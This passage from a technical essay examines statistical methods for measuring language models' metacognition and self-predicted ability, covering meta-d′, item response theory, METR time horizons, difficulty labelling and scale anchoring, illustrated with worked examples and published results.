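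Fleming tested HMeta-d on simulated groups of 20 people with 20 to 400 trials each. With fewer than about 200 trials per person, the older methods rejected the true average ratio far too often. HMeta-d kept these false rejections under control down to about 50 trials. Its prior was centred near a ratio of 1, which could have made it look good when the true ratio was 1, so Fleming repeated the simulations with true ratios of 0.5 and 1.5. HMeta-d still recovered them, except that every method overestimated the ratio when d′ was high and each person had only about 20 trials.

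Pooling matters less for language models that answer short questions, because an evaluator can easily collect 10,000 answers from each model. It would be more useful for agents, since each attempt at a long task is expensive. But the method requires a choice between two answers, which an agent repairing software doesn't make.

### Three language models on two-way choices

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied meta-d′ to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, all released in August or September 2025. In three tasks, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They gave a confidence rating from 1 to 5 with each answer. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others, which was enough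 to analyse every model and task separately.

| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
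| Deleted "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Every M-ratio was below 1. GPT-5's M-ratio hardly changed from task to task, although its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. Across all nine rows, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′. Ranking results by AUROC can also give a different order from ranking them by M-ratio. DeepSeek on the first task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

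Differences in how the models used the confidence scale, as well as differences in d′, help explain why AUROC varies so much. The models used the full scale only on the first task, and Mistral mostly used two of the five ratings on the others. Coarse ratings produce ties, which pull AUROC towards 0.5. With a fine-grained scale, Mistral's meta-d′ of 0.86 on the deleted-"the" task would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.64 instead of the observed 0.55. Meta-d′ accounts for coarse ratings because the analyst estimates the confidence cut-offs along with it.

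Signal detection theory can also measure how a model responds to stakes. In a second experiment, the prompt described one of the two answers as risky. On the speech-or-writing task, GPT-5 gave the risky answer less often, and its criterion moved from −0.13 to −1.21 or +1.00, depending on which answer was risky. DeepSeek's criterion moved much less, to −0.43 or +0.23. An analyst who looked only at the answers could have mistaken this caution for a loss of ability.

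### Questions without two choices

Most questions that people ask language models have more than two possible answers. Cacioli (2026) preregistered a meta-d′ analysis of open-ended trivia questions for *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* but then abandoned the measure. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, for a total of 224,000 trials. The study measured confidence as the average log-probability that a model assigned to the words of its answer, so the results are not about stated confidence.

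An open-ended task has no hits or false alarms from which to calculate d′. An analyst can force the data into the required form by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of stimulus and the confidence levels as the responses. But then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and their ratio is close to 1 for any model. Cacioli found that the remaining differences between models almost entirely reflected whether confidence varied more among right answers or among wrong ones.

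The replacement is a measure from information theory:

metacognitive information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right, and I is the amount by which knowing the confidence reduces it. Suppose a model gets half its answers right, so H is 1 bit. If 80% of its high-confidence answers and 20% of its low-confidence answers are right, knowing the confidence leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the measure is 0.28. The measure doesn't require a two-way choice or assume normal distributions.

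| Model | Share correct, TriviaQA | Information, TriviaQA | Information, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 48% | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56% | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58% | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 63% | 0.151 | 0.108 |

These differences affect how much accuracy improves when a model keeps only its more confident answers. Keeping the more confident half of the TriviaQA answers raised the share correct by 26 percentage points for Llama-3-8B-Base and 17 for Gemma-2. For all four models, confidence was least informative on science and technology questions.

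An earlier version of the study reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence. That result came largely from a grading error, in which the automatic grader often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences and lowered Mistral's measured accuracy by 13 points. After the correction, the rank correlation between accuracy and the information in a model's confidence was −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0 on Natural Questions, but neither figure means much with only four models.

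The new measure solves the problem of open-ended questions, but it loses most of the correction for ability that made meta-d′ attractive, because dividing by H adjusts only for the share of correct answers. For example, an ideal observer with two confidence levels, divided at one standard deviation from the criterion, would score 0.04 with a d′ of 1 and 0.13 with a d′ of 2. In Cacioli's data, metacognitive information also ranked the models exactly as AUROC did.

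Even where d′ exists, dividing by it is risky when it is small. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), Cacioli ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 questions with its weights stored at two levels of numerical precision. The M-ratio for arts questions rose from 0.61 to 1.54, going from the lowest of the four subjects to the highest, while the AUROC ranking of the subjects stayed the same. All the d′ values were below 0.9. Cacioli later rejected meta-d′ for open-ended questions, so these ratios don't measure self-monitoring properly, but they show how unstable the division can be. Very easy tests also cause problems. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) treats its M-ratios as exploratory, partly because several scores were close to perfect.

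### Easy and hard items in one pool

The more serious limitation for estimating ability and self-predicted ability is that the standard meta-d′ model has no parameter for item difficulty. It assumes that all items of each kind come from one distribution of evidence. Laboratory experimenters can come close to meeting this assumption by showing stimuli of nearly constant difficulty, but the items in a benchmark may range from trivial to almost impossible.

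Suppose a language model answers 200 two-choice questions, half easy and half hard, with no bias towards either answer. It correctly identifies each question as easy or hard and states its true success rate for that group, but it cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones within a group.

| Items | Right | Stated confidence | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 90 | 90% on each | 0.50 | 0 |
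| 100 hard | 60 | 60% on each | 0.50 | 0 |
| All 200 | 150 | 90% or 60% | 0.70 | about 1.3 |

Within each group of questions, easy or hard, the model's confidence contains no information about which answers are right. In the pooled data, the model is highly confident on 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Its d′ is 1.35, but an ideal observer would need a d′ of about 1.72 to produce those percentages. The M-ratio is therefore about 1.27, which would normally be read as better self-monitoring than an ideal observer's, even though the model's confidence only separates easy questions from hard ones.

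Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, found the same inflation in real data. In the experiment they reanalysed, 31 people judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast, while a computer continually adjusted the contrast to keep them at about 71% correct. Using all 500 trials per person raised the average M-ratio by 0.18 and AUROC by 0.03 compared with using only the trials at each person's most common contrast, although d′ was about the same. The inflation was larger for people who saw a wider range of contrasts.

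Rahnev and Fleming recommend calculating the measures separately at each level of difficulty and then averaging them. Comparing test-takers on the same pooled items doesn't necessarily remove the inflation, because it can differ between them, as Guggenmos (2021) points out in *Measuring metacognitive performance*. Guggenmos also notes that the M-ratio still depends slightly on task performance. In the study of GPT-5, DeepSeek and Mistral, some sentences were presumably much easier to classify than others, so the M-ratios of 0.65 to 0.90 may be too high. If language models mostly share a sense of which items are hard, as Moran and Whiting found for factual questions, measures calculated from pooled data will count each model's knowledge about the items as self-monitoring.

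### Why meta-d′ gives no self-predicted ability

Meta-d′ measures discrimination, which *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) calls metacognitive sensitivity. Like AUROC, meta-d′ depends only on the order of the confidence ratings.

If a model lowered all its stated confidences by 20 points, its self-predicted ability would fall, but its d′, meta-d′ and M-ratio would stay the same. The estimated confidence cut-offs would not change either, because they are positions on the evidence scale and the same evidence would still separate each rating from the next.

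A two-way choice also makes self-predicted ability harder to define. The chance of success on very hard items approaches 50%, because guessing gets half the answers right on average, so the difficulty at which stated confidence crosses 50% would have no useful meaning. An analyst would need a Rasch formula that allows for guessing, and would have to define ability as the difficulty at which the chance of success is 75%, halfway between guessing and certainty, and self-predicted ability as the difficulty at which stated confidence is 75%.

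Confidence stated before an attempt also fits the theory poorly, because the ideal observer judges an answer by the evidence that produced it, and no answer exists yet.

### Adding the items

Item effects can go into a signal-detection model in much the same way as into an item response model. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, a reanalysis of experiments in which people judged whether arguments were valid, uses a simple version. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* writes the probability that person p accepts argument s as

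P("valid") = Φ(μ + ξₚ + ηₛ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is an overall average, ξₚ is the person's departure from it and ηₛ is the argument's. With a logistic curve instead of Φ, this has the same form as the Rasch model, although it describes the tendency to accept an argument rather than to judge it correctly.

Software for doing this with meta-d′ already exists. The developers of hmetad, the successor to HMeta-d, now recommend it for fitting the model. It lets both people and items affect d′ and the M-ratio:

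d′ᵢⱼ = average d′ + person effect + item effect

log M-ratioᵢⱼ = average log M-ratio + person effect + item effect

A worked example for hmetad simulates 50 people who each respond once to both versions of 10 items, giving 1,000 trials. The true average M-ratio was 0.61, and the estimate was 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.95. The trials were enough to fit the model but not to measure the ratio precisely, and the software warned of problems with the fit.

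To prepare a factual benchmark for this analysis, an evaluator could turn each question into one true and one false statement and ask a language model to judge each statement in a separate conversation. The item effects on d′ would then account for differences in difficulty. Ignoring item effects can also make chance results look significant, which is why *Type-1 error inflation in the traditional by-participant analysis to metamemory accuracy* (Murayama and Sakaki, 2014) criticises the common practice of calculating one accuracy score per person and then testing the group average.

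For open-ended questions and agent tasks, it is easier to bring the idea behind meta-d′ into the joint model. For confidence stated after answering, the confidence equation for language models becomes:

logit cᵢⱼ = αᵢ − κᵢbⱼ + δᵢyᵢⱼ + fⱼ + eᵢⱼ

As before, yᵢⱼ is 1 if model i solved item j and 0 if it did not. The new parameter δᵢ is how much higher the model's log-odds of confidence are after a right answer than after a wrong one to an equally difficult item. Dividing δᵢ by τᵢ, the typical size of the error eᵢⱼ, expresses this difference in standard deviations, like d′. For the model with 100 easy and 100 hard questions, δ would correctly be zero. To find self-predicted ability, the analyst averages the predicted confidence over right and wrong answers at each difficulty, then finds the difficulty where that average is 50%.

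Unlike the M-ratio, δ/τ does not compare a model with an ideal observer of the same ability, so a stronger model could still have an advantage. δ/τ also depends on the item term fⱼ. If an item is harder than its estimated difficulty, language models will tend to fail it and be less confident about it. Without fⱼ, the equation would attribute some of that lower confidence to δ, and the inflation from pooling easy and hard items would return.

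## What fixes the ability scale when nobody has labelled difficulty?

Every equation in the joint model contains an item's difficulty, and most of the worked examples so far have taken it as known. If people have labelled the items, the analyst knows it at least roughly. Without labels, the analyst has to infer difficulty from the same results that measure ability, and has to choose the zero of the scale and sometimes its unit.

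### Human time as the label

METR's time horizons label each task's difficulty with the time t that people take to complete it. Since t is known, the only unknowns in the formula for the log-odds of success, β × (log h − log t), are the agent's horizon h and slope β. METR can therefore fit each agent's curve separately, and the result doesn't depend on which other agents took the test.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

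horizon at p = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's study, the 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86.

Self-predictions fit on this axis too. With the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, the confidence line is logit c = α − κ log t, and it crosses 50% at a self-predicted horizon of

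h* = e^(α/κ)

Suppose an agent has a real horizon of 2 hours. It states 80% confidence on 30-minute tasks and 50% on 4-hour tasks, so its self-predicted horizon is 4 hours. The ability gap is log 4 − log 2 = 0.69, or more simply, the agent overestimates its horizon by a factor of 2. Its κ is 0.67. On this scale, the confidences are all correct only if h* = h and κ = β. The second condition is no longer κ = 1 because a unit of log time need not equal a unit of log-odds.

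### How good are the labels?

METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length. Where no usable human time exists, a researcher estimates one, and 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 4. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks lack a valid measured time. Measured times are scarcest for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of them were eight hours or longer, and it had timed people on only five of those.

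The effect of these errors on the ability gap depends on whether they are systematic or random. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is a serious error when estimating what an agent can do in a working day. But if every human time is 2.3 times too long, h and h* are both 2.3 times too long, and their ratio is still right.

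Random errors don't cancel this way. They flatten the confidence line, as errors in inferred difficulties do, but they also flatten the success curve. This moves each 50% point farther from the average task. If random error makes up a fifth of the variance in the labels, both points' distances from the average task grow by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and so does the gap between the two points. An agent that overestimates its horizon by a factor of 2 would then appear to overestimate it by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.4.

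To estimate how label noise affects real horizons, METR added more random noise to the labels, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to labels with no noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR puts little weight on the exact figure and can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

The scale is also weak near its upper end because no task in that suite takes a person more than 30 hours. The data therefore show little about where a strong agent's success curve falls, and the curve's shape depends heavily on the easy tasks. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the better record shortened its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve no longer had to be shallow enough to allow for failures on trivial tasks. Using a single slope for all agents predicted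 held-out tasks better than using a separate slope for each, but it means agents can no longer be fitted separately. A confidence line would have the same weakness if an agent occasionally stated low confidence on a trivial task.

METR has since extended the suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include some estimated to take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers to score. On such a task people have to judge both success and length, so the success score is uncertain as well as the length label.

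Even a perfectly measured human time may be a poor measure of difficulty for AI. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is one example from software. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found only a weak relation between human time and AI success on video understanding and across a broad range of paid work. The formula would still give a time horizon in those domains, but we could learn little from it about which tasks an agent can do.

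### Labels from language models

People's time is expensive, so a benchmark's developer may ask language models for the difficulty labels instead. For WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, the developer asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 how long a typical human researcher would need to reach each of five scores on 17 tasks. The resulting time horizons ran from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and doubled about every five months, much like METR's. But the four models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of 10. The developer had guessed the times for three of the tasks beforehand, and those guesses were 3 to 8 times lower than the models' estimates. Nobody has timed people on the tasks, so there is no way to tell which estimates were closer.

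Circularity is a worse problem for self-prediction. Suppose a model judges an item of difficulty b to have difficulty b + v, where v is its error, and bases both its difficulty label and its confidence on that judgement. Its confidence will then follow its labels perfectly, however bad they are, but its results won't follow them perfectly.

Using a model's own difficulty labels to set the scale can completely hide its overconfidence. For example, a model might have ability 1 and self-predicted ability 2, on items with an average difficulty of 0, with errors in its labels that vary as much as the true difficulties. Half of the variation in its labels is then error, so the items it labels 2 have an average true difficulty of only 1. It solves half of those items and states 50% confidence on them. By its own labels, its ability and self-predicted ability are both 2, so its ability gap is zero.

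Random errors in human times stretch both 50% points, but here only the success curve moves. Taking the labels from other models helps to the extent that those models make different mistakes. If language models largely agree on what is hard, as Moran and Whiting found for factual questions, some of the circularity will remain.

### Origin and unit

Now take all the labels away. In the Rasch model the results depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction:

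θ − b = (θ + 5) − (b + 5)

Unlimited data could not reveal which version is right, so the origin of the scale is not identified. The Rasch model does fix the unit, because it sets every item slope to 1. The 2PL model leaves even that open, since an analyst can double all the abilities and difficulties and halve all the slopes:

a(θ − b) = (a/2)(2θ − 2b)

Analysts settle the matter by convention.

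| Convention | What it fixes | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Average item difficulty is 0 | Origin | Common with the Rasch model |
| Abilities have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | Origin and unit | *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* |
| Easiest item is 0 and hardest is 1 | Origin and unit | Sun and colleagues |
| Typical difficulty at the shortest and longest human times equals the logarithm of those times | Origin and unit | Nguyen and Fithian |

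A statement such as "this model's ability is 1.3" therefore means nothing until the reader knows the convention. The ability gap is sturdier. If the analyst adds s to every difficulty, the same confidences give a new line:

logit c = α − κb = (α + κs) − κ(b + s)

The intercept becomes α + κs, so self-predicted ability becomes (α + κs)/κ = θ* + s. Ability also shifts by s, to θ + s, so the difference between them is still θ* − θ. This works because a confidence of 50% means even odds on any scale.

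Changing the unit does change the gap. If the scale stretches by a factor of 2, a gap of +1 becomes +2. The gap's sign and the ratio between two models' gaps stay the same, but its size depends on the choice of unit. When the unit is the standard deviation of ability, adding a few very weak models to the sample makes the unit larger and every model's gap smaller. On Sun and colleagues' 0 to 1 scale, adding one item can also shrink the gaps. If difficulties run from −3 to 3, a gap of 1 becomes 0.17 on that scale, and adding an item of difficulty 5 reduces it to 0.13.

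One way around this is to report the gap as a chance of success. If a model has a gap of +1 in Rasch units, its log-odds of success are −1 on items where it predicts a 50% chance of success, so it succeeds on 27% of them. Under the 2PL model, the log-odds on such items are a × (θ − θ*). The stretching cancels there too, but the chance of success now depends on the item's slope.

An analyst can also convert abilities to human time after estimating them. Nguyen and Fithian describe the general recipe: infer the difficulties from the AI models' results, fit a curve that converts human time to difficulty, and then use the curve in reverse to convert each ability to a length of time. An analyst could convert self-predicted ability the same way. Where the curve is flat, a model that can do 3-minute tasks and believes it can do 30-minute tasks would overestimate its time horizon tenfold, even though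 the gap between its actual and self-predicted ability would be small.

### One model on its own

Suppose an evaluator has one model, a set of unlabelled items, one attempt at each and one in-advance confidence for each. Assume that difficulty is normally distributed across the items, with its average set to 0. There are five unknowns:

- θ, which is also the model's average log-odds of success
- s, the spread of those log-odds across items
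- α and κ, the intercept and slope of the confidence line
- τ, the noise in the confidences

The data contain only four relevant quantities: the share of items solved, the mean and spread of the confidences (in log-odds), and the correlation between confidence and success. These can't determine five unknowns, however many items there are.

The three models in the table below produce the same data. Each solves 65% of the items. Their log-odds of confidence have a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 1.41, and a correlation of 0.42 with success.

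| s | θ | κ | τ | θ* | Ability gap | Success where θ* = b | Two attempts agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.79 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.91 | +0.1 | 47% | 64% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | +1.0 | 27% | 72% |
| 4 | 1.66 | 0.21 | 1.15 | 4.83 | +3.2 | 4% | 83% |

One of these models judges its ability almost perfectly and another is wildly overconfident. (The calculation uses a normal curve that never differs from the Rasch curve by more than a percentage point. With the Rasch curve itself, the three data sets would differ in minute details of shape that no realistic test could detect.)

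A single attempt at each item can't show how much the model's chance of success varies between items. A model that solves 65% of the items may have a moderate chance on nearly all of them, or may be certain to solve some and certain to fail the others. If the chances barely vary, the observed variation in confidence looks like a strong response to small differences. If they vary enormously, the same variation looks like a weak response to large differences, and the line relating confidence to chance of success is so shallow that it crosses 50% confidence far away.

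Repeated attempts fix this, as the last column suggests. Each of the three models would have a different rate of agreement between its first and second attempts, so two attempts per item are enough in principle to find s, and everything else can then be found from s.

With enough attempts, the evaluator can even do without the assumption about how difficulty is distributed, because each item's log-odds of success, x = θ − b, can come directly from the share of successful attempts. The confidence line is then

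logit c = (α − κθ) + κx

and the ability gap is the intercept of this line divided by its slope. For the model in the middle row, the intercept is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so it states about 62% on items that it solves half the time, and its gap is 0.5/0.5 = +1.

This line is similar to an ordinary calibration curve. A calibration curve groups items by stated confidence and shows how often the model succeeds, while this line starts from the chance of success and shows the confidence. The two differ because confidence is noisy. For the middle model, items on which it states 50% have an average log-odds of success of 0, so a calibration curve would look correct at that point even though the ability gap is +1. This happens because those items include many on which noise had lowered its confidence. For one model, the latent scale therefore adds a way to separate noise from bias. It doesn't measure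 ability in a way that carries over to another test, because its zero is the average of the items in this one.

Repeated attempts also add less information than their number suggests. METR typically runs each agent eight times on each task, and Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of these sets of runs were unanimous. A model that treated the runs as independent and predicted success from how long the task takes humans would give about 60%. A unanimous set gives an infinite estimate of the log-odds, even though eight successes out of eight are compatible, at the 95% level, with any success rate above about 69%, and 32 out of 32 with any rate above 91%. Most of the information about where the curve crosses 50% therefore has to come from the minority of tasks with mixed results.

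### Difficulty from other models' results

With many models, the evaluator can use the other models' results to estimate how hard each item is, then judge each model's successes and confidences against those estimates. The resulting measure of ability reflects more than the model's own record, but it depends on which other models are included.

Extra items don't compensate for a shortage of models, because each item adds its own unknown difficulty and does little to help estimate the difficulty of the others. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, fitted the 2PL model to 29 language models and 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They had 12,412 answers in total, but only 29 from which to estimate each item's difficulty and slope. Some of the estimated slopes reached the maximum of 5 that the researchers had set. They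 also prompted the models for a confidence with every answer, so they collected both of the tables a joint model needs, but their analysis used only the answers.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test of this situation in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated results under three item response models, so they knew the true values. They then compared four estimation tools: marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over an assumed distribution of ability; Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameters; variational inference, which approximates the result of such sampling faster; and a neural network. Across 18,000 conditions, the classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable tools could give unreliable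 rankings and item parameters when there were few AI models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

The second condition is easy to meet by accident, because a typical sample of language models has a cluster of strong recent ones and a long tail of small or old ones.

Repeated attempts partly make up for having few models. Sun and colleagues used 12 models but gave them up to 32 attempts per item. If the Rasch model held exactly, 384 attempts could reduce the standard error of an item's difficulty to about 0.10, compared with 0.58 for one attempt per model. But real AI models are unexpectedly good at some items and unexpectedly bad at others, and repetition doesn't average that out. If these departures from the Rasch model have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, 12 models leave an error of about 0.29 in each difficulty, however many attempts they make. Nguyen and Fithian dealt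 with this by letting runs of the same agent on the same task be correlated, which gives extra runs less weight.

### Relatives in the sample

Related models are not independent test-takers, so a sample that includes them provides less evidence about difficulty than an independent sample of the same size. *Position* (2023), an early case for testing AI with the methods of human testing, reports a sign of this dependence. Models from the same manufacturer behaved consistently when a test chose each question based on a model's earlier answers.

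Suppose five developers each supply four models, and results on an item correlate at 0.5 between models from the same developer after allowing for ability. The 20 models then provide as much information about the item's difficulty as 20/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 8 independent ones, and the smallest possible standard error of the difficulty estimate is 0.71 instead of 0.45. Prompt variants of the same model, such as the five per model that Chen and colleagues used, are even more closely related. If the variants of one model correlate at 0.8, their 100 test-takers are equivalent to about 24 independent ones.

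A developer with more models in the sample also has more influence on the difficulty scale. If half the sample comes from one developer whose models are weak at geometry, geometry items will look hard, and another developer's model that is good at geometry and correctly predicts its success will look overconfident on them. Re-estimating the difficulties with each developer left out in turn would show how much the ability gaps depend on any one developer. Resampling whole developers instead of single models would give intervals that better reflect the uncertainty.

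### Items that everybody passes or fails

An item that every model fails has no finite difficulty estimate under the Rasch or 2PL model, just as a model with a perfect record has no finite ability estimate. In the 2PL model, if an item perfectly separates the stronger models from the weaker ones, its best-fitting slope is infinite.

Analysts often delete items with no variation, since they contain no information about which models are better. Sharma and colleagues dropped 85 of 513 questions (17%) because all 29 models had failed them. But those questions are important for measuring self-prediction. Every answer was wrong, so whatever confidence a model stated was entirely overconfidence. A simple calibration gap would include that overconfidence if the questions were kept.

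Keeping such items requires a prior, and their estimated difficulty depends on that prior. Suppose 29 models of ability 0 all fail an item. Its estimated difficulty is 2.4 under a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 4.1 if the standard deviation is 3. A model that states 50% confidence on this item looks more overconfident under the wider prior, even though the data are the same. It would be sensible to report the overconfidence under both priors.

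Priors clearly help with estimating slopes. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* split its models into two halves and picked the 25 items with the steepest estimated slopes in one half. On one benchmark, these items kept 28% of their estimated slope in the other half without priors and 68% with priors. On another, the figure rose from 38% to 76%. Those estimates came from up to 192 models, far more than most studies have.

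### Anchor items that later models have learned

New models arrive every month, and a scale fitted in spring has a different origin from one fitted in autumn. Test-builders connect two such scales through anchor items, which both groups have attempted. The exams in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) show how this works with students. Some took exams written by AI and others took questions from standardized tests, and their answers to a shared pre-test put everyone's ability on one scale. With the Rasch model, the calculation is just a shift:

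shift = average anchor difficulty in the old fit − average anchor difficulty in the new fit

The analyst adds this to every ability and difficulty in the new fit.

The method assumes that the anchors are as hard as they used to be. Students rarely see the questions in advance, but a public benchmark can end up in the training data of every later model. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmark scores reflect both real capability and memorised items. Suppose half the anchors have leaked, and that this raises the newer models' log-odds on them by 2. In the new fit the anchors look easier by 1 on average, so the analyst shifts the whole scale up by 1, and every new model appears one unit more able than it is. Its self-predicted ability rises by the same amount. The shift therefore doesn't change the ability gap, but it would undermine a claim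 that this year's models rate themselves higher than last year's.

METR's data suggest that a few public tasks can greatly change a model's estimated ability, even if none has leaked. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, most agents' time horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a few AI research engineering tasks. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at this kind of work.

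A developer can also move the scale without having the actual items. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the earlier suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading agents. Most were in cybersecurity and machine learning, and a company could buy training data for just those skills. Its models' improvement on those tasks would be real, but the scale would record it as a gain in general ability.

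Analysts can check for leaked anchors by comparing the anchors with one another. The difference in difficulty between two items doesn't depend on the origin, so it should be the same in both fits, apart from estimation error. An anchor that has become 2 units easier relative to the others stands out. If all the anchors have leaked to the same degree, the differences don't change, and the results look the same as if the new models were more able. Analysts can tell those two explanations apart only by using fresh or private items.

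## Can misjudged ability be told apart from misjudged difficulty?

An agent that takes on a task it cannot do may have overrated itself or underrated the task. A record of its past failures should help with the first mistake, and better information about the task should help with the second. But an analyst can't tell which mistake the agent made from its stated confidence alone, even with unlimited data and the true difficulty of every task.

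### Four parameters and two numbers

Suppose a language model arrives at its stated confidence like this:

logit c = g(s − γb − λ)

Here s is the model's perceived ability, or where it would place itself on the scale. As in Kumar and colleagues' equation, an item of difficulty b has a perceived difficulty of γb + λ, so a γ below 1 makes items seem too similar in difficulty and a negative λ makes them seem easier. The new parameter, g, sets how extreme the model's stated confidence is relative to its internal estimate. A model with an internal estimate of log-odds 2, or an 88% chance of success, will state 88% if g is 1 but only 73% if g is 0.5.

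Multiplying out the brackets gives

logit c = g(s − λ) − gγ × b

This is the confidence line, with α = g(s − λ) and κ = gγ. Collecting more confidences makes the estimates of α and κ more precise, but these two numbers can't determine the four parameters g, s, λ and γ. The scatter of the confidences around the line doesn't help, because its size is another unknown.

In the three-test example, the model had ability 1 and its predictions followed the line logit c = 1 − 0.5b. Each of these explanations produces exactly that line.

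| Explanation | s | λ | γ | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It overrates its ability | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Every item looks too easy | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Items look too much alike | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| It underrates its ability, but most items look far too easy | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In every case the model states a 73% chance of success at difficulty 0, 62% at difficulty 1 and 50% at difficulty 2. Overestimating its own ability and underestimating the difficulty of the tasks produce the same predictions.

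When items look more alike in difficulty than they are, a general error about difficulty has no clear meaning. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 0, an item of difficulty 2 looks like a 1 and an item of difficulty −2 looks like a −1, so hard items look too easy and easy items look too hard. The zero of the scale is a convention, and if the analyst moved it to what is now difficulty 2, the same judgements would give λ = −1 instead of 0.

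### How published models divide the error

Psychologists have to attribute the error to misjudged ability or misjudged difficulty, and they have made different choices. Kumar and colleagues in effect set g to 1 and centre perceived ability on real ability, which attributes any shared error to perceived difficulty. In *Human Mental Models of Self, Others, and AI Agents*, a thesis that includes their animal-photograph experiments, Kumar (2024) interprets a positive λ as people overestimating difficulty and therefore underestimating their scores. Underestimated ability would explain the participants' underconfidence equally well.

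Jansen and colleagues made the opposite choice. They fixed the average perceived difficulty at 0 and let the average of people's prior beliefs about their ability vary, so general optimism had to appear as optimism about ability. Setting the average perceived difficulty to −1 and lowering the prior beliefs about ability by one unit would have fitted the predictions equally well. Luby and colleagues took a third approach in their equation for fingerprint examiners, where reports depend on real ability and difficulty and the error is a bias in reporting.

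The choice can change what an analyst concludes about a particular AI model. Suppose three models all have g = 1 and γ = 1.

| | Model E | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Self-predicted ability | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Ability gap | +1.5 | +1 | +2 |
| If perceived ability centres on real ability: error about ability | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| If perceived ability centres on real ability: error about difficulty | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
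| If perceived difficulty is correct: error about ability | +1.5 | +1 | +2 |

Model F is overconfident under either assumption. But if perceived ability is assumed to centre on real ability, F appears to underrate its ability by half a unit, on items that look 1.5 units easier than they are. F appears to underrate itself only because E and G are more overconfident. The centring assumption may be reasonable for a large sample of people, whose errors about themselves might cancel out. Language models, though, learn from similar text and go through similar training, so they could easily all overrate themselves.

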